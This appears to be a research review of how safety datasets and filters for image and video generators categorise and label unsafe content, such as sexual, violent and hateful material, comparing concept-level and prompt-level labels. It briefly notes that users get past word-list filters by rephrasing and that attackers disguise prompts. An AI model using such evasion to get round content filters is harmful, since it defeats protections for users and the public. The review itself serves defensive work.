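# Categories of unsafe content in generative AI safety datasets, and whether to label concepts or prompts

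## What a safety dataset labels

A safety dataset for generative AI is a collection of prompts, images or videos labelled for harm. Developers of image and video generators use such datasets to train safety filters, the classifiers that block unwanted material, and to test how much still gets through. Most of the datasets sort harmful content into broad categories, such as sexual content, violence, hate and extremism, and illegal or regulated content, and then mark each prompt as safe or unsafe. Some also label the unsafe concept that the prompt expresses, such as "murder" or "bribery". Researchers disagree about how useful these extra labels are, and about whether a filter should learn to recognise the concept or classify the prompt directly as safe or unsafe.

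### How a request becomes an image or a video

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Usually, a neural network called a text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by these numbers, until a picture remains. Many systems run these steps on a compressed version of the picture to save computation. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) describes this technique, latent diffusion, as the standard one for image and video models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a different design, in which the image generator is part of the language model itself and can also transform input pictures.

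A text-and-image-to-video model takes a picture and a prompt. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain in *ConceptGuard* that the picture sets the opening state, style or main object of the video, and the prompt directs the motion and change that follow. Veo 3.1 Lite, a video model from Google DeepMind (2026), accepts text and images and returns video with sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a newer model as a step towards creating and editing "anything from any input". Picture inputs matter for safety because a user can put the harmful part of a request in the picture and write a harmless prompt.

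### Where the filters sit

Stopping a harmful request before generation takes the least computation, because no image is generated. The simplest filter at this stage is a list of forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image safety, includes one with a separate dictionary for each kind of content: 20 terms for bloody content, 202 for political figures, and 440 for logos. Users can get past such a list by rephrasing, so developers also use trained classifiers. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters, tests several, including NSFW-T, which flags a prompt when its toxicity score passes 0.5, and OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a separate score for each category of harm. Pictures that users upload need checking too. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the filters around Veo cover input images and videos as well as prompts.

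Other methods change the output during generation instead of blocking the request. Safe Latent Diffusion steers denoising away from harmful concepts. PromptGuard attaches a learned embedding to the prompt's embedding. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) notes that Safe Latent Diffusion adapts poorly to new threats because it relies on what the generator already represents as unsafe.

A filter can inspect the output after generation. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes the Safety Checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, which replaces any image it classifies as unsafe with a black one. Video requires more checks. For Sora 2, a video service that has since closed, OpenAI checked frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Commercial services tend to combine several checks. In the system that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images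 2.5 System Card* documents, a language model first checks the request against policy. A second model examines all text and pictures that enter the generator, then examines the result before the user sees it.

Apart from word lists, most of these filters learn from labelled examples. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) argues that a classifier of safe and unsafe prompts needs a large annotated dataset to cover most of the situations a developer wants to block. To block something new, such as the name of a president who took office after training, the developer has to retrain the classifier. Labels can also affect the generator itself. *Beyond the Safety Tax* notes that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 used filters to censor its training data, so a mistake in the labels can leave a model unable to draw something.

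### One prompt and its labels

Liu and colleagues use a mild example that will serve for every kind of label: the prompt "a man gets murdered".

| Label | What it records | Entry for "a man gets murdered" |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The broad class of unsafe content | Violence |
| Concept-level label | The specific unsafe concept that the input expresses | Murder |
| Prompt-level label | One verdict on the whole prompt | Unsafe |
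| Modality-level label | Separate verdicts on the text and the image of a pair | Text unsafe; image safe, if the paired picture shows a man waiting for a bus |
| Output-based label | A verdict on what the model generated | Unsafe if the picture shows a killing, safe if it shows a detective at a desk |

A concept is a specific thing, act or idea, named by a word or short phrase, that a dataset treats as unsafe. A concept list is the set of concepts that researchers use to build a dataset or that a filter checks its inputs against. Many papers call it a "blacklist". The list might include "murder", "stabbing" and "bombing" under violence, whereas a dataset that recorded only the category would label all three "violence". Some datasets also include safe counterparts, which are unsafe prompts rewritten to remove the unsafe concept. For a prompt about murder, Liu and colleagues suggest "a man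 gets kissed", which keeps the man but removes the killing.

A prompt-level label is a prediction about the output, and it can be wrong. OpenAI wrote prompts to draw out images that break its rules and ran them through its complete system. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it tested, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. Sexual prompts were the exception, with only 10.4% ending in a safe image. The safeguards may have made some of the images safe, so the 77.0% is not a measure of how many prompts were harmless. Still, an "unsafe" label on a prompt is a poor guide to the image this system produces. An ordinary prompt can also lead to unsafe output. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict", for which the model could generate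 extreme gore.

One approach is to label the images a prompt produces. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) puts a category and a concept into an instruction to write scene descriptions that contain the concept's word. A generator makes ten images from each of the 7,640 resulting prompts, and a model that can interpret images labels an image unsafe when it assigns any unsafe category a probability above 0.5. A prompt therefore does not count as unsafe merely because it mentions a knife, but its label depends on the generator and on chance. The same prompt can yield nine harmless images and one violent one, so the dataset's statistics include both the share of unsafe images and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image.

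Datasets of image-text pairs can label the caption and the image separately, because one may be unsafe when the other is not. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless captions around unsafe concepts and an image generator to illustrate them, then labelled each caption and each image. Both were unsafe in 52.3% of the pairs, only the text in 30.5%, only the image in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%. For instance, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, while a benign caption about an operating room may produce disturbing surgical imagery. Labelling every pair "unsafe" would therefore have mislabelled the caption, the image or both in 47.7% of cases. These shares depend on automatic labels, at least for the captions, though people also validated the annotations.

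Datasets with concept-level labels also label samples as safe or unsafe. CoPro, the dataset behind Latent Guard, contains unsafe prompts and their safe counterparts, and ConceptRisk, which Ma and colleagues built for video, does the same for prompts and pictures. Poppi and colleagues criticise CoPro and similar datasets for giving each sample a single safe/unsafe label where two would be more accurate. The dispute is over what else to record, and whether a filter should learn to predict that a prompt is unsafe or that it expresses a particular concept, such as murder, and is unsafe because it matches that concept.

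### How a filter compares a prompt with a concept

A filter that looks for concepts has to connect "a man is stabbed to death" with "murder" although the word does not appear. It does so through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image, so that similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the angle between them. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

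cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model represented each text with just two numbers, with "murder" as (4, 3), "a man gets murdered" as (3, 4) and "a man gets kissed" as (0, 5). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of "murder" to the murder prompt is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the kissing prompt is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / 25 = 0.60. A filter with a cutoff of 0.9 would block the murder prompt and allow the kissing prompt. Real embeddings are far longer (Ma and colleagues use embeddings with 768 entries), but the arithmetic is the same.

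Real text encoders do not separate such prompts cleanly, because every word in a prompt affects its embedding, including words that are irrelevant to a filter, such as "a man gets". Liu and colleagues say this makes an off-the-shelf encoder of limited use for detecting a concept within a sentence, so they train an additional component to do it.

Most of this work starts from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their *N* texts and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Training raises the scores of the *N* true pairs and lowers those of the *N*²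 − *N* mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had more than a billion mismatches.

In symbols, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of image *i* and text *j*. The penalty for image *i* is

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a number that the model also learns and that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The penalty is small when the image's own text scores well above all the others in the batch. The same calculation runs for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

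This is contrastive training, in which a model learns from examples of what belongs together and what does not. The pairs don't have to be images and captions. Latent Guard, for example, uses safe counterparts because its training pulls the concept "murder" towards the prompt "a man gets murdered" and pushes it away from "a man gets kissed".

CLIP is convenient for safety work because several generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL, already use its text encoder, so a filter can reuse the text embeddings they compute. CLIP also maps images and text into the same space, so a filter can compare an uploaded photograph directly with the word "murder". But CLIP learned its associations from the web, including harmful ones, without labels marking which were harmful.

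### The argument for naming concepts

Liu et al. and Ma et al. both argue that a filter should detect unsafe concepts. Their argument can be stated in five premises.

1. Unsafe inputs express identifiable concepts.
2. Learning to name the concept helps a filter to detect unsafe inputs.
3. Naming the concept also exposes risk outside the prompt's wording, for instance in an accompanying picture.
4. The presence of a listed concept is a good sign that the input is harmful.
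5. The absence of every listed concept is a good sign that the input is safe.

Latent Guard's decision rule assumes that a prompt is unsafe if a listed concept is present and safe if none is. The filter measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the prompt and each concept on the list, and it classifies the prompt as safe only if every distance reaches a set threshold. A single close match blocks the prompt, even if the context makes the match innocent. A harmful prompt passes if the list contains nothing close to its harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on the chosen concepts, and they leave it to users to adapt the list.

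A developer could reject that rule and still want concept-level labels. The labels might improve training, or help explain to a moderator why the filter stopped a prompt, while a separate step decides what to block. Harmless prompts that contain a listed concept are therefore evidence against using the list as a filter, but much weaker evidence against recording concepts in the data.

Calling a concept "a good sign" of harm is also a claim about frequency, so one harmless request for the murder scene in *Macbeth* does not refute it. The claim depends on how often users send such requests, and on how serious it is to block one wrongly compared with letting a harmful one through. Datasets that start from a concept list are poorly suited to testing this claim because their construction assumes it. Each unsafe prompt contains a listed concept, and each safe counterpart is the same prompt after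 a language model has removed that concept. A filter can therefore score well on such data even if the concepts are only loosely linked to harm in real requests.

Some unsafe inputs may not express an identifiable concept. OpenAI's rules for Sora 2 prohibited using another person's likeness without permission, and OpenAI acknowledged that some forms of misuse "require additional information to be appropriately evaluated". A request for a video of a named woman dancing at a party may be harmless if she agreed to it and a violation if she didn't, but neither the prompt nor the picture shows whether she agreed.

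## How datasets divide unsafe content into categories

Developers of safety datasets have not agreed on a list of categories. The best-known early list for image generators comes from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a 2023 benchmark of about 4,700 prompts from real users. Its seven categories are sexual content, violence, hate, self-harm, illegal activity, harassment and shocking content. Researchers still use this list. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), for example, reports results for each category. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses five categories that it describes as common in dataset curation: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. This second list adds politics but has no category for self-harm or illegal activity.

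The table below compares the main schemes. ViSU is a dataset of image-text pairs, UnsafeBench is a set of labelled images, and LlavaGuard is a filter for images. T2ISafety and T2VSafetyBench test image and video generators, respectively, and the counts for both come from the comparison in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. The table also includes four schemes that were made for text or cover it, because a filter that checks prompts is a text classifier. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard are filters from Google and Meta, AILuminate is a chatbot benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and AEGIS2.0 is a dataset of 34,248 prompts and chatbot exchanges from Nvidia. The last column marks schemes that allow several categories per item.

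| Scheme | Year | Medium | Number of categories | Several per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 2023 | Image prompts | 7 | Yes |
| ViSU | 2024 | Image-text pairs | 20 | |
| UnsafeBench | 2024 | Images | 11 | |
| T2VSafetyBench | 2024 | Video prompts | 12 | |
| LlavaGuard | 2024 | Images | 9 | |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | Text | 4 | Yes, in separate runs |
| T2ISafety | 2025 | Image prompts | 12 | |
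| AEGIS2.0 | 2025 | Text | 12 core, 9 finer | Yes |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 2025 | Text | 12 | |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Text and images | 14 | Yes |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 2025 | Image prompts | 6 broad, 14 finer | Yes |

### Why categories overlap

The datasets define their categories by at least four criteria: what an image shows (nudity, blood, weapons), who is targeted (hate, harassment), what the law prohibits (illegal activity, copyright infringement), and how the content affects the viewer (shocking or disturbing content). I2P uses all four criteria across its seven categories.

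*T2I-RiskyPrompt* explains the reasons for its categories more openly than most datasets do. It draws on the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies, and identifies three grounds for concern: content that offends users, exposes a company to legal liability, or provokes public controversy. The resulting groupings are sometimes odd, with theft and drug crime listed alongside pornography as content that offends users, and a picture of Elsa from *Frozen* listed under legal liability.

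Even categories of the same kind can overlap, since a picture can show both nudity and blood. Overlap becomes common when a dataset mixes categories based on different principles. A picture of a crowd beating a man because of his religion shows violence, targets a religious group, depicts a crime and may shock whoever sees it, so four of I2P's seven categories fit. If a dataset allows only one label, annotators have to decide which principle takes priority, and two careful annotators can decide differently. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* labels an example of a samurai decapitating his enemy as "weapons and conflicts", but "bloody content" would fit just as well.

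For *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pooled 119,561 prompts from eight open datasets. The original labels were inconsistent, so they had the language model GPT-4o mini relabel the prompts under a single scheme. They took 16 categories from AIR 2024, a four-level taxonomy of 314 risks drawn from regulations and company policies, and added "benign" and "harmful, other". They checked 1,316 labels by hand and estimated that the model's label fitted the definition for 96% of sexual prompts, 77% of violent or extremist ones, 75% of hateful ones and 39% of those about fundamental rights. Prompts about fundamental rights overlapped with several other categories and needed more than one label.

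This pattern partly fits the explanation that the categories mix different principles. A reader can usually tell whether a prompt describes sex, whereas a violation of fundamental rights may take the form of violence, harassment or surveillance. But the criminal activities category, which depends on law, scored 91%. The figures for the rarer categories are also rough, because most are based on about 30 prompts each.

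The new labels also often differed from the original ones. Most prompts originally labeled as discrimination or bias were relabeled as sexual content, and a high proportion of "criminal activity" prompts were relabeled as economic harm. Combining datasets by matching category names will therefore mix different kinds of content.

### Few categories or many

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptGuard*, defend a scheme with four categories: sexually explicit, violent, political and disturbing. They count self-harm as violence because the World Health Organization's definition of violence includes violence against oneself. They place harassment under disturbing content because it causes distress, and divide hate speech between the political and disturbing categories. They keep the list short mainly because PromptGuard trains a separate safety embedding for each category and attaches all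 of them to the user's prompt, so a long list would fragment the defence.

They also tested a separate embedding for self-harm. On self-harm prompts, 44.5% of the images from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe. The four original embeddings reduced this to 14.5%, so the broad categories prevented most of the unsafe images. The self-harm embedding alone reduced it only to 23.5%, but all five together reduced it to 10.3%. The further drop suggests that a finer category helps, but it could also come from adding a fifth safety embedding of any kind, which they did not test.

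*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from text for longer lists. The researchers found that their filter was better at telling safe from unsafe items when its instructions listed the nine finer categories as well as the 12 core ones. They attribute the gain to harms such as phishing, malware and unauthorised advice, which appear in the test data but have no core category. This is a good argument for covering more kinds of harm, but a weaker one for splitting a category that already covers the harm, such as dividing violence into weapons and blood.

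Splitting a category helps locate a model's weaknesses. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* separates explicit from borderline pornography, and found a difference between them that a single category would have missed. It generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a detector flagged either one. With PixArt, an open image model, 20.8% of the explicit prompts and 59.5% of the borderline ones succeeded.

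However, finer labels are harder to verify. Bavalatti and colleagues wanted at least 30 hand-checked prompts per category. They reached that number for their 18 categories by oversampling the rare ones, but not for the 45 categories at the next level of AIR 2024. Labels at that level also depend on whether the model first assigned the right broader category.

Developers can add categories after annotation begins. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators choose "Other" when no category fitted, then either pick from a list of further hazards or describe the hazard in their own words. The team later standardised these responses into the nine finer categories. This can reveal harms the designers had not thought of, if those harms occur in the data and annotators recognise them.

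### One label, several labels or a grade

Bavalatti and colleagues gave each prompt one category and concluded that future datasets should allow several. The choice matters most when a policy changes. Suppose a dataset labels a picture of someone being beaten for their religion only as violence, and a developer who makes war films decides to permit violence. The picture would then be allowed, although it may still break the rule against hate. If it were also labeled as hate, it would stay blocked.

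T2I-RiskyPrompt produces its multiple labels by having GPT-4o assign each prompt to subcategories, and people then verify the assignments. AEGIS2.0 uses three language models to label chatbot replies. A reply is labelled unsafe only if at least two of the models judge it unsafe, but its list of categories includes every one that any of the models named.

Ghosh and colleagues also gave their human annotators an intermediate label, "Needs Caution", for ambiguous items, to avoid labelling uncertain content as unsafe unnecessarily. Services can treat these items as safe or unsafe, depending on how cautious they want to be, without relabelling the data. Each item had at least three annotations, with agreement of about 74%, and this level of disagreement suggests that the label is useful. The filters trained on the data still return only "safe" or "unsafe", so someone has to decide how to classify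 the ambiguous items before training.

"Needs Caution" expresses doubt about whether an item is harmful. A severity grade expresses how harmful it is. Most benchmarks for image generators record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe they are, as *InGuard* (2026) points out. An exception is *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which grades images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme within each category. Two sets of its self-harm results show what the grades add:

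| Grade | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 28.1% | 65.5% |
| Mild | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Moderate | 44.2% | 7.2% |
| Extreme | 17.7% | 15.7% |

With a yes-or-no label, 71.9% of the first set would count as unsafe, compared with 34.5% of the second. Nearly all of the difference is in images graded moderate. The share of extreme images, which a developer would presumably most want to prevent, is almost the same in both sets.

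### Written reasons and written policies

Besides categories, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* records a written reason for each prompt. Annotators looked at the risky images the prompt had produced and identified the visible elements that made them risky. For a prompt about a masked man breaking into a jewellery shop, the category is "theft and robbery", and the reason is that the image shows a masked person looting jewellery. Such a reason is close to a concept-level label, but it is a full sentence and describes the image rather than the prompt.

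The written reasons also make evaluation easier. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gave a small vision-language model a description of the risky elements expected from a prompt and asked whether the generated image contained them. The model was right 91.8% of the time, well ahead of existing detectors, but unlike a deployed filter, it was told what to look for. The result supports using written reasons to test generators, where the prompt is known in advance, but is much weaker evidence for using them to moderate whatever users request.

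A policy-conditioned filter takes a written policy as input along with the item it is checking, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the filter. LlavaGuard does this for images and SafeWatch for video. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so checking for several categories requires running it several times.

Such filters can apply a rule that was not in their training data, but how well they do so depends partly on their training. Ghosh and colleagues mixed their safety data with examples that teach a model to keep a conversation to permitted topics. The resulting filter was better at following new safety policies, perhaps because both tasks require applying a newly given instruction. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* notes that filters of this type also need carefully worded policies to classify images accurately.

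A policy can contain conditions, such as prohibiting weapons except in museums or historical scenes, whereas a concept list can only include "weapon" or leave it out. Policy-conditioned filters still need labelled data for training and testing, and those labels follow someone's policy. If the dataset records only "unsafe", a developer with a different policy cannot tell which labels still apply. Recording categories, concepts or written reasons makes it easier to work out a new verdict from the old annotation.

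### What the open datasets cover

About 49% of the prompts that Bavalatti and colleagues pooled concern sexual content, 25.6% are benign, and no other harmful category exceeds 7.72%. The table gives the counts for the categories and subcategories they discuss in most detail. The counts for "benign" and "harmful, other" are calculated from percentages.

| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Sexual: adult content | 40,322 |
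| Sexual: non-consensual nudity | 9,222 |
| Sexual: erotic content | 4,899 |
| Sexual: monetised content | 1,784 |
| Benign | about 30,600 |
| Hate and toxicity | 8,660 |
| Harmful, other | about 7,800 |
| Violence and extremism | 3,790 |
| Manipulation | 91 |

Adult content alone outnumbers violence and extremism by more than ten to one. Only 67 of the violence and extremism prompts concern using or developing weapons. Bavalatti and colleagues also found little on discrimination, misinformation, fraud, political terrorism or eating disorders. In total, 98.4% of the prompts are in English. The subcategory counts are less certain than the category counts because the researchers did not check the subcategory labels by hand.

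About two-thirds of the harmful prompts are sexual, and this imbalance distorts any score calculated on the whole collection. A filter that caught all the sexual prompts and nothing else would detect about two-thirds of the harmful prompts, despite missing all the hate, violence and fraud.

Much of the imbalance comes from a single dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, which contributes 55,993 prompts. These are captions that models generated from explicit images, and they are repetitive. The nonsense word "araffe", apparently a captioning error, occurs nearly 3,000 times. The average cosine distance between two prompts is 0.59, compared with 0.91 for CoPro, the dataset behind Latent Guard. CoPro's prompts are probably more varied because its method starts from many different concepts. A large number of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee broad coverage, even within the sexual category.

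Bavalatti and colleagues counted a prompt as benign if it did not explicitly request a harmful image. The 25.6% benign share therefore includes prompts that attackers had disguised and innocent-looking prompts that researchers wrote to test whether a model would produce something harmful anyway. A developer cannot treat the whole share as harmless examples for teaching a filter what to allow.

### What a single unsafe rate hides

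Safety reports often summarise a generator with one number, the share of its outputs that are unsafe. Two models in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* have almost the same average and very different weaknesses:

| Share of prompts that produced a risky image | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 20.8% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 91.2% |
| Illegal trade | 52.6% | 88.7% |
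| Average of 14 subcategories | 79.0% | 77.4% |

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* infers that PixArt's creators suppressed pornography specifically. It reports similar signs in the pornography results of two later Stable Diffusion models, but no comparable effect for other kinds of content.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness over time. They tested 17 image models with downloadable weights, released between October 2022 and early 2026. They used 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. The share of images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply while nudity stayed flat, so neither the overall rate nor the nudity rate alone shows how the models changed.

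Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers are removing nudity from their training data but filtering other harmful material less. They also suggest that the overall rise may be due to newer models being more capable and drawing more realistic pictures, which can raise the measured rate even if safeguards have not weakened. The trend is moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between release date and unsafe rate.

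Comparing released models cannot separate these causes, so Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model several times and varied the share of unsafe images in its training data. On the test set, 16.6% of the model's outputs were unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe images, and 20.6% were unsafe when it contained 1.2%, the share in the original data. The number of training images in a category was a poor predictor of its effect. Weapons and substance abuse made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but added only 0.8 percentage points to the unsafe rate, whereas nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8. A developer therefore could not have told from the total number of unsafe images which ones were most worth removing.

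Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the amount of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on images of nudity to generate it well, whereas hate depends more on how a viewer interprets the scene. This explanation is plausible, but the counts are small. Self-harm appeared in about 23 of 10,000 outputs from the model trained without unsafe images and 18 from the model trained on the original data, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

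The overall rate of unsafe outputs also depends on the prompts. On the safe prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe material was in the training data. The rates near 20% come from a test set in which nine in ten prompts are adversarial, so they do not describe what an ordinary user would see.

The measured rate of unsafe content also depends on the filter. Friedrich and colleagues ran four filters on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe, ShieldGemma 1.7%, Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker 2.4% and Llama Guard 12.8%. On a smaller shared set of images, the other three agreed with LlavaGuard in only 62% to 70% of cases. The filters disagree partly because they differ in strictness and partly because they use different category lists, and a filter cannot flag a harm that its policy leaves out. Under all four filters,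 the model trained without unsafe images still had a lower unsafe rate than the models trained with them. A single filter can therefore show whether one model is safer than another under its own policy, but unsafe rates from different filters are not comparable. A model whose developer tried to prevent only illegal material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, may meet that standard and still score badly on LlavaGuard's nine categories.

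## Where the lines fall: sexual content, violence, hate and extremism, regulated content

Two datasets can use the same category name but draw its boundary in different places. A safety policy often sets the boundary with two lists, one of what content should not do and one of what it can do. For example, under LlavaGuard's image policy, as reproduced in *CompAgent* (2025), an image should not express hateful or demeaning sentiments about people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, but it can inform people about discrimination and deal with historical events that involved hate. *LlavaGuard* (2024) explains that a developer can adapt the policy by moving items between the lists. Most hard cases concern the second list, because its exceptions depend on purpose and context, which a picture often doesn't show.

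### Sexual content

*SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image filter, defines sexual content broadly to include sexual acts, suggestive poses or clothing, images intended to arouse, visible genitals or explicit nudity, and nudity without an educational or artistic context. A photograph of a marble Venus matches the item on explicit nudity, but the item on context suggests that it should be exempt. A diagram that teaches breast self-examination raises the same problem.

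Separating nudity from sexual content makes such cases easier to handle, because a service can then ban pornography and still allow life drawing. LlavaGuard has one category for nudity and another for sexual content, and its developers warn that a filter without detailed guidelines might ban all nudity, including images needed in education and medicine. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study of social media moderation, has a label for artistic, photographic or editorial nudity without sexual intent.

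Suggestive images of clothed people are harder to classify. SafeVision's definition includes them, but its phrase "suggestive poses or attire" may also fit a swimwear advertisement, a dancer or a wrestler. Whether a generated image is "intended to arouse" is also difficult to judge, since the only evidence of intent may be the prompt, which an image-only filter doesn't have. One test prompt from Ghosh and colleagues asks for digital art of a man in bed with two women sitting over him. They count it as unsafe even though it mentions no nudity, so calling an image art does not exempt it.

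Policies separate sexual material involving minors from other sexual content. Ghosh and colleagues gave it its own category because they expected services to want to moderate it in isolation. Their general sexual category permits discussion of sexuality and sexual health, whereas the category for minors permits only information about sex education for schools. If a dataset filed both under "sexual", a service that allowed adult material would have no label for what it must still block. The law is also stricter on material involving minors. Many countries criminalise possession as well as distribution, and British law extends the offence to computer-generated images. Researchers therefore cannot collect example images as they would for other categories.

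Whether a sexual image of a real adult is legal depends on consent. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 generally makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, even if the image is AI-generated. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further in England and Wales by making it an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to. A user who generates one and keeps it private could therefore commit an offence in London but not the federal publishing offence in New York. A picture of an invented person might look the same and break neither law, so a label based only on what the picture shows cannot separate these cases.

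### Violence

LlavaGuard's policy, as quoted in *CompAgent*, prohibits images that show people planning or engaging in violence, or that encourage it. Applied without exceptions, this would cover boxing matches and most paintings of battles. Other schemes divide the category by what makes the image objectionable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* uses one label for explicit or disturbing imagery, especially gore, and another for threats, incitement and the promotion of harm. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records whether an image contains weapons, graphic violence (real or fictional), self-harm or combat sport, and whether it has a news, archive or medical context.

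A picture of an open abdomen during surgery is graphic but not violent, so it fits a label for disturbing imagery but not one for violence. If a dataset only has a label for violence, annotators must either call surgery violent or leave a picture that may upset viewers unlabeled.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the most detailed exceptions. It tests filters against five policies that Google's Gemini model wrote for the purpose. The policies resemble a real service's rules, though they don't belong to one, and give examples of what each rule allows and bans. One policy allows factual news images of the aftermath of a conflict, educational pictures of surgery, and scenes from horror films. It bans close-ups of fatal accidents posted without context to shock people, and pictures of mutilation with joking captions. In several of these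 examples, the same picture could be allowed or banned depending only on its caption or the reason for posting it.

The exception for news fits generated images poorly. A photograph of a massacre may deserve protection because it records a real event, whereas a generated picture in the same style records nothing and could mislead people who take it for a photograph. The case for allowing historical illustrations is stronger, since a textbook can use a drawing of a battle without presenting it as evidence.

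Self-harm usually has its own category or subcategory. The policies in Piao and colleagues' test ban encouraging or glorifying self-harm, giving instructions for it, showing graphic self-inflicted injuries, and glorifying extreme thinness. A picture of healed scars in a recovery campaign is a hard case because it shows the results of self-harm while discouraging it. Under Ghosh and colleagues' policy, a chatbot should direct people who express a wish to harm themselves to appropriate health resources. A separate label helps here because the system couldn't identify these cases from the label "violence" alone.

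A threat can be violent without showing blood or wounds. Piao and colleagues give the example of a private message with a photograph of a weapon, the recipient's name and address, and the words "I know where you live." Another example is a political leader in the crosshairs of a rifle. By contrast, the most permissive policy allows a protest sign reading "Punch all Nazis", on the grounds that it is political hyperbole and does not direct anyone to attack a specific person.

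### Hate and extremism

Hate policies usually protect people from attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion, nationality, disability, gender and sexual orientation. *SafeVision* adds visual detail: hateful symbols, negative stereotypes, and comparisons of groups to animals or objects. Extremism overlaps with hate but concerns support for an organisation or ideology, and such support need not insult anyone. The test policies from Piao and colleagues combine the two by banning the promotion of ideologies based on hate, discrimination or violence.

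The symbols in an image don't always show whether it is hateful. SafeVision's list of hate symbols contains the swastika, SS runes and the Ku Klux Klan hood, but also the Celtic cross and the skull and crossbones. White supremacists use a version of the Celtic cross, but the cross is also common in Irish churchyards. The skull and crossbones appears on pirate flags and bottles of poison. Even the swastika is a religious symbol for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and one of the policies in Piao and colleagues' test explicitly permits that use. The same policy allows a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a neutral news photograph of a protest where people carry political symbols, but it bans SS lightning bolts in a profile picture that signals allegiance.

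A protester may carry a placard with a swastika to endorse Nazism or to accuse a politician of it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that displaying a swastika is not punishable where the opposition to Nazism is obvious, for instance when the symbol is crossed out. An annotator who follows this reasoning has to look for a line through the symbol and perhaps read the rest of the placard.

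Some policies contain conflicting rules on quoted slurs. Ghosh and colleagues' hate policy states that content should not contain slurs, but it also permits "contextualized hate speech", which discusses hate without inciting it. A generated illustration of a segregationist's placard for a history lesson could fall under both rules, and an annotator would have to decide which takes priority. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* asks moderators to consider cultural context, language and intent when distinguishing hate speech from vigorous criticism, satire or commentary. This advice is sensible but leaves much to the moderator's judgement.

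Extremist propaganda may look peaceful. A recruitment poster might show smiling volunteers handing out food under the flag of a terrorist organisation. It contains no violence or slurs, and without the flag it could be an advertisement for a charity. Piao and colleagues give a similar example of recruitment material, a digital poster that uses a violent group's iconography to attract members. To label such an image, an annotator needs to recognise the flag and know the group's status, which can differ between countries and change over time.

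### Illegal and regulated content

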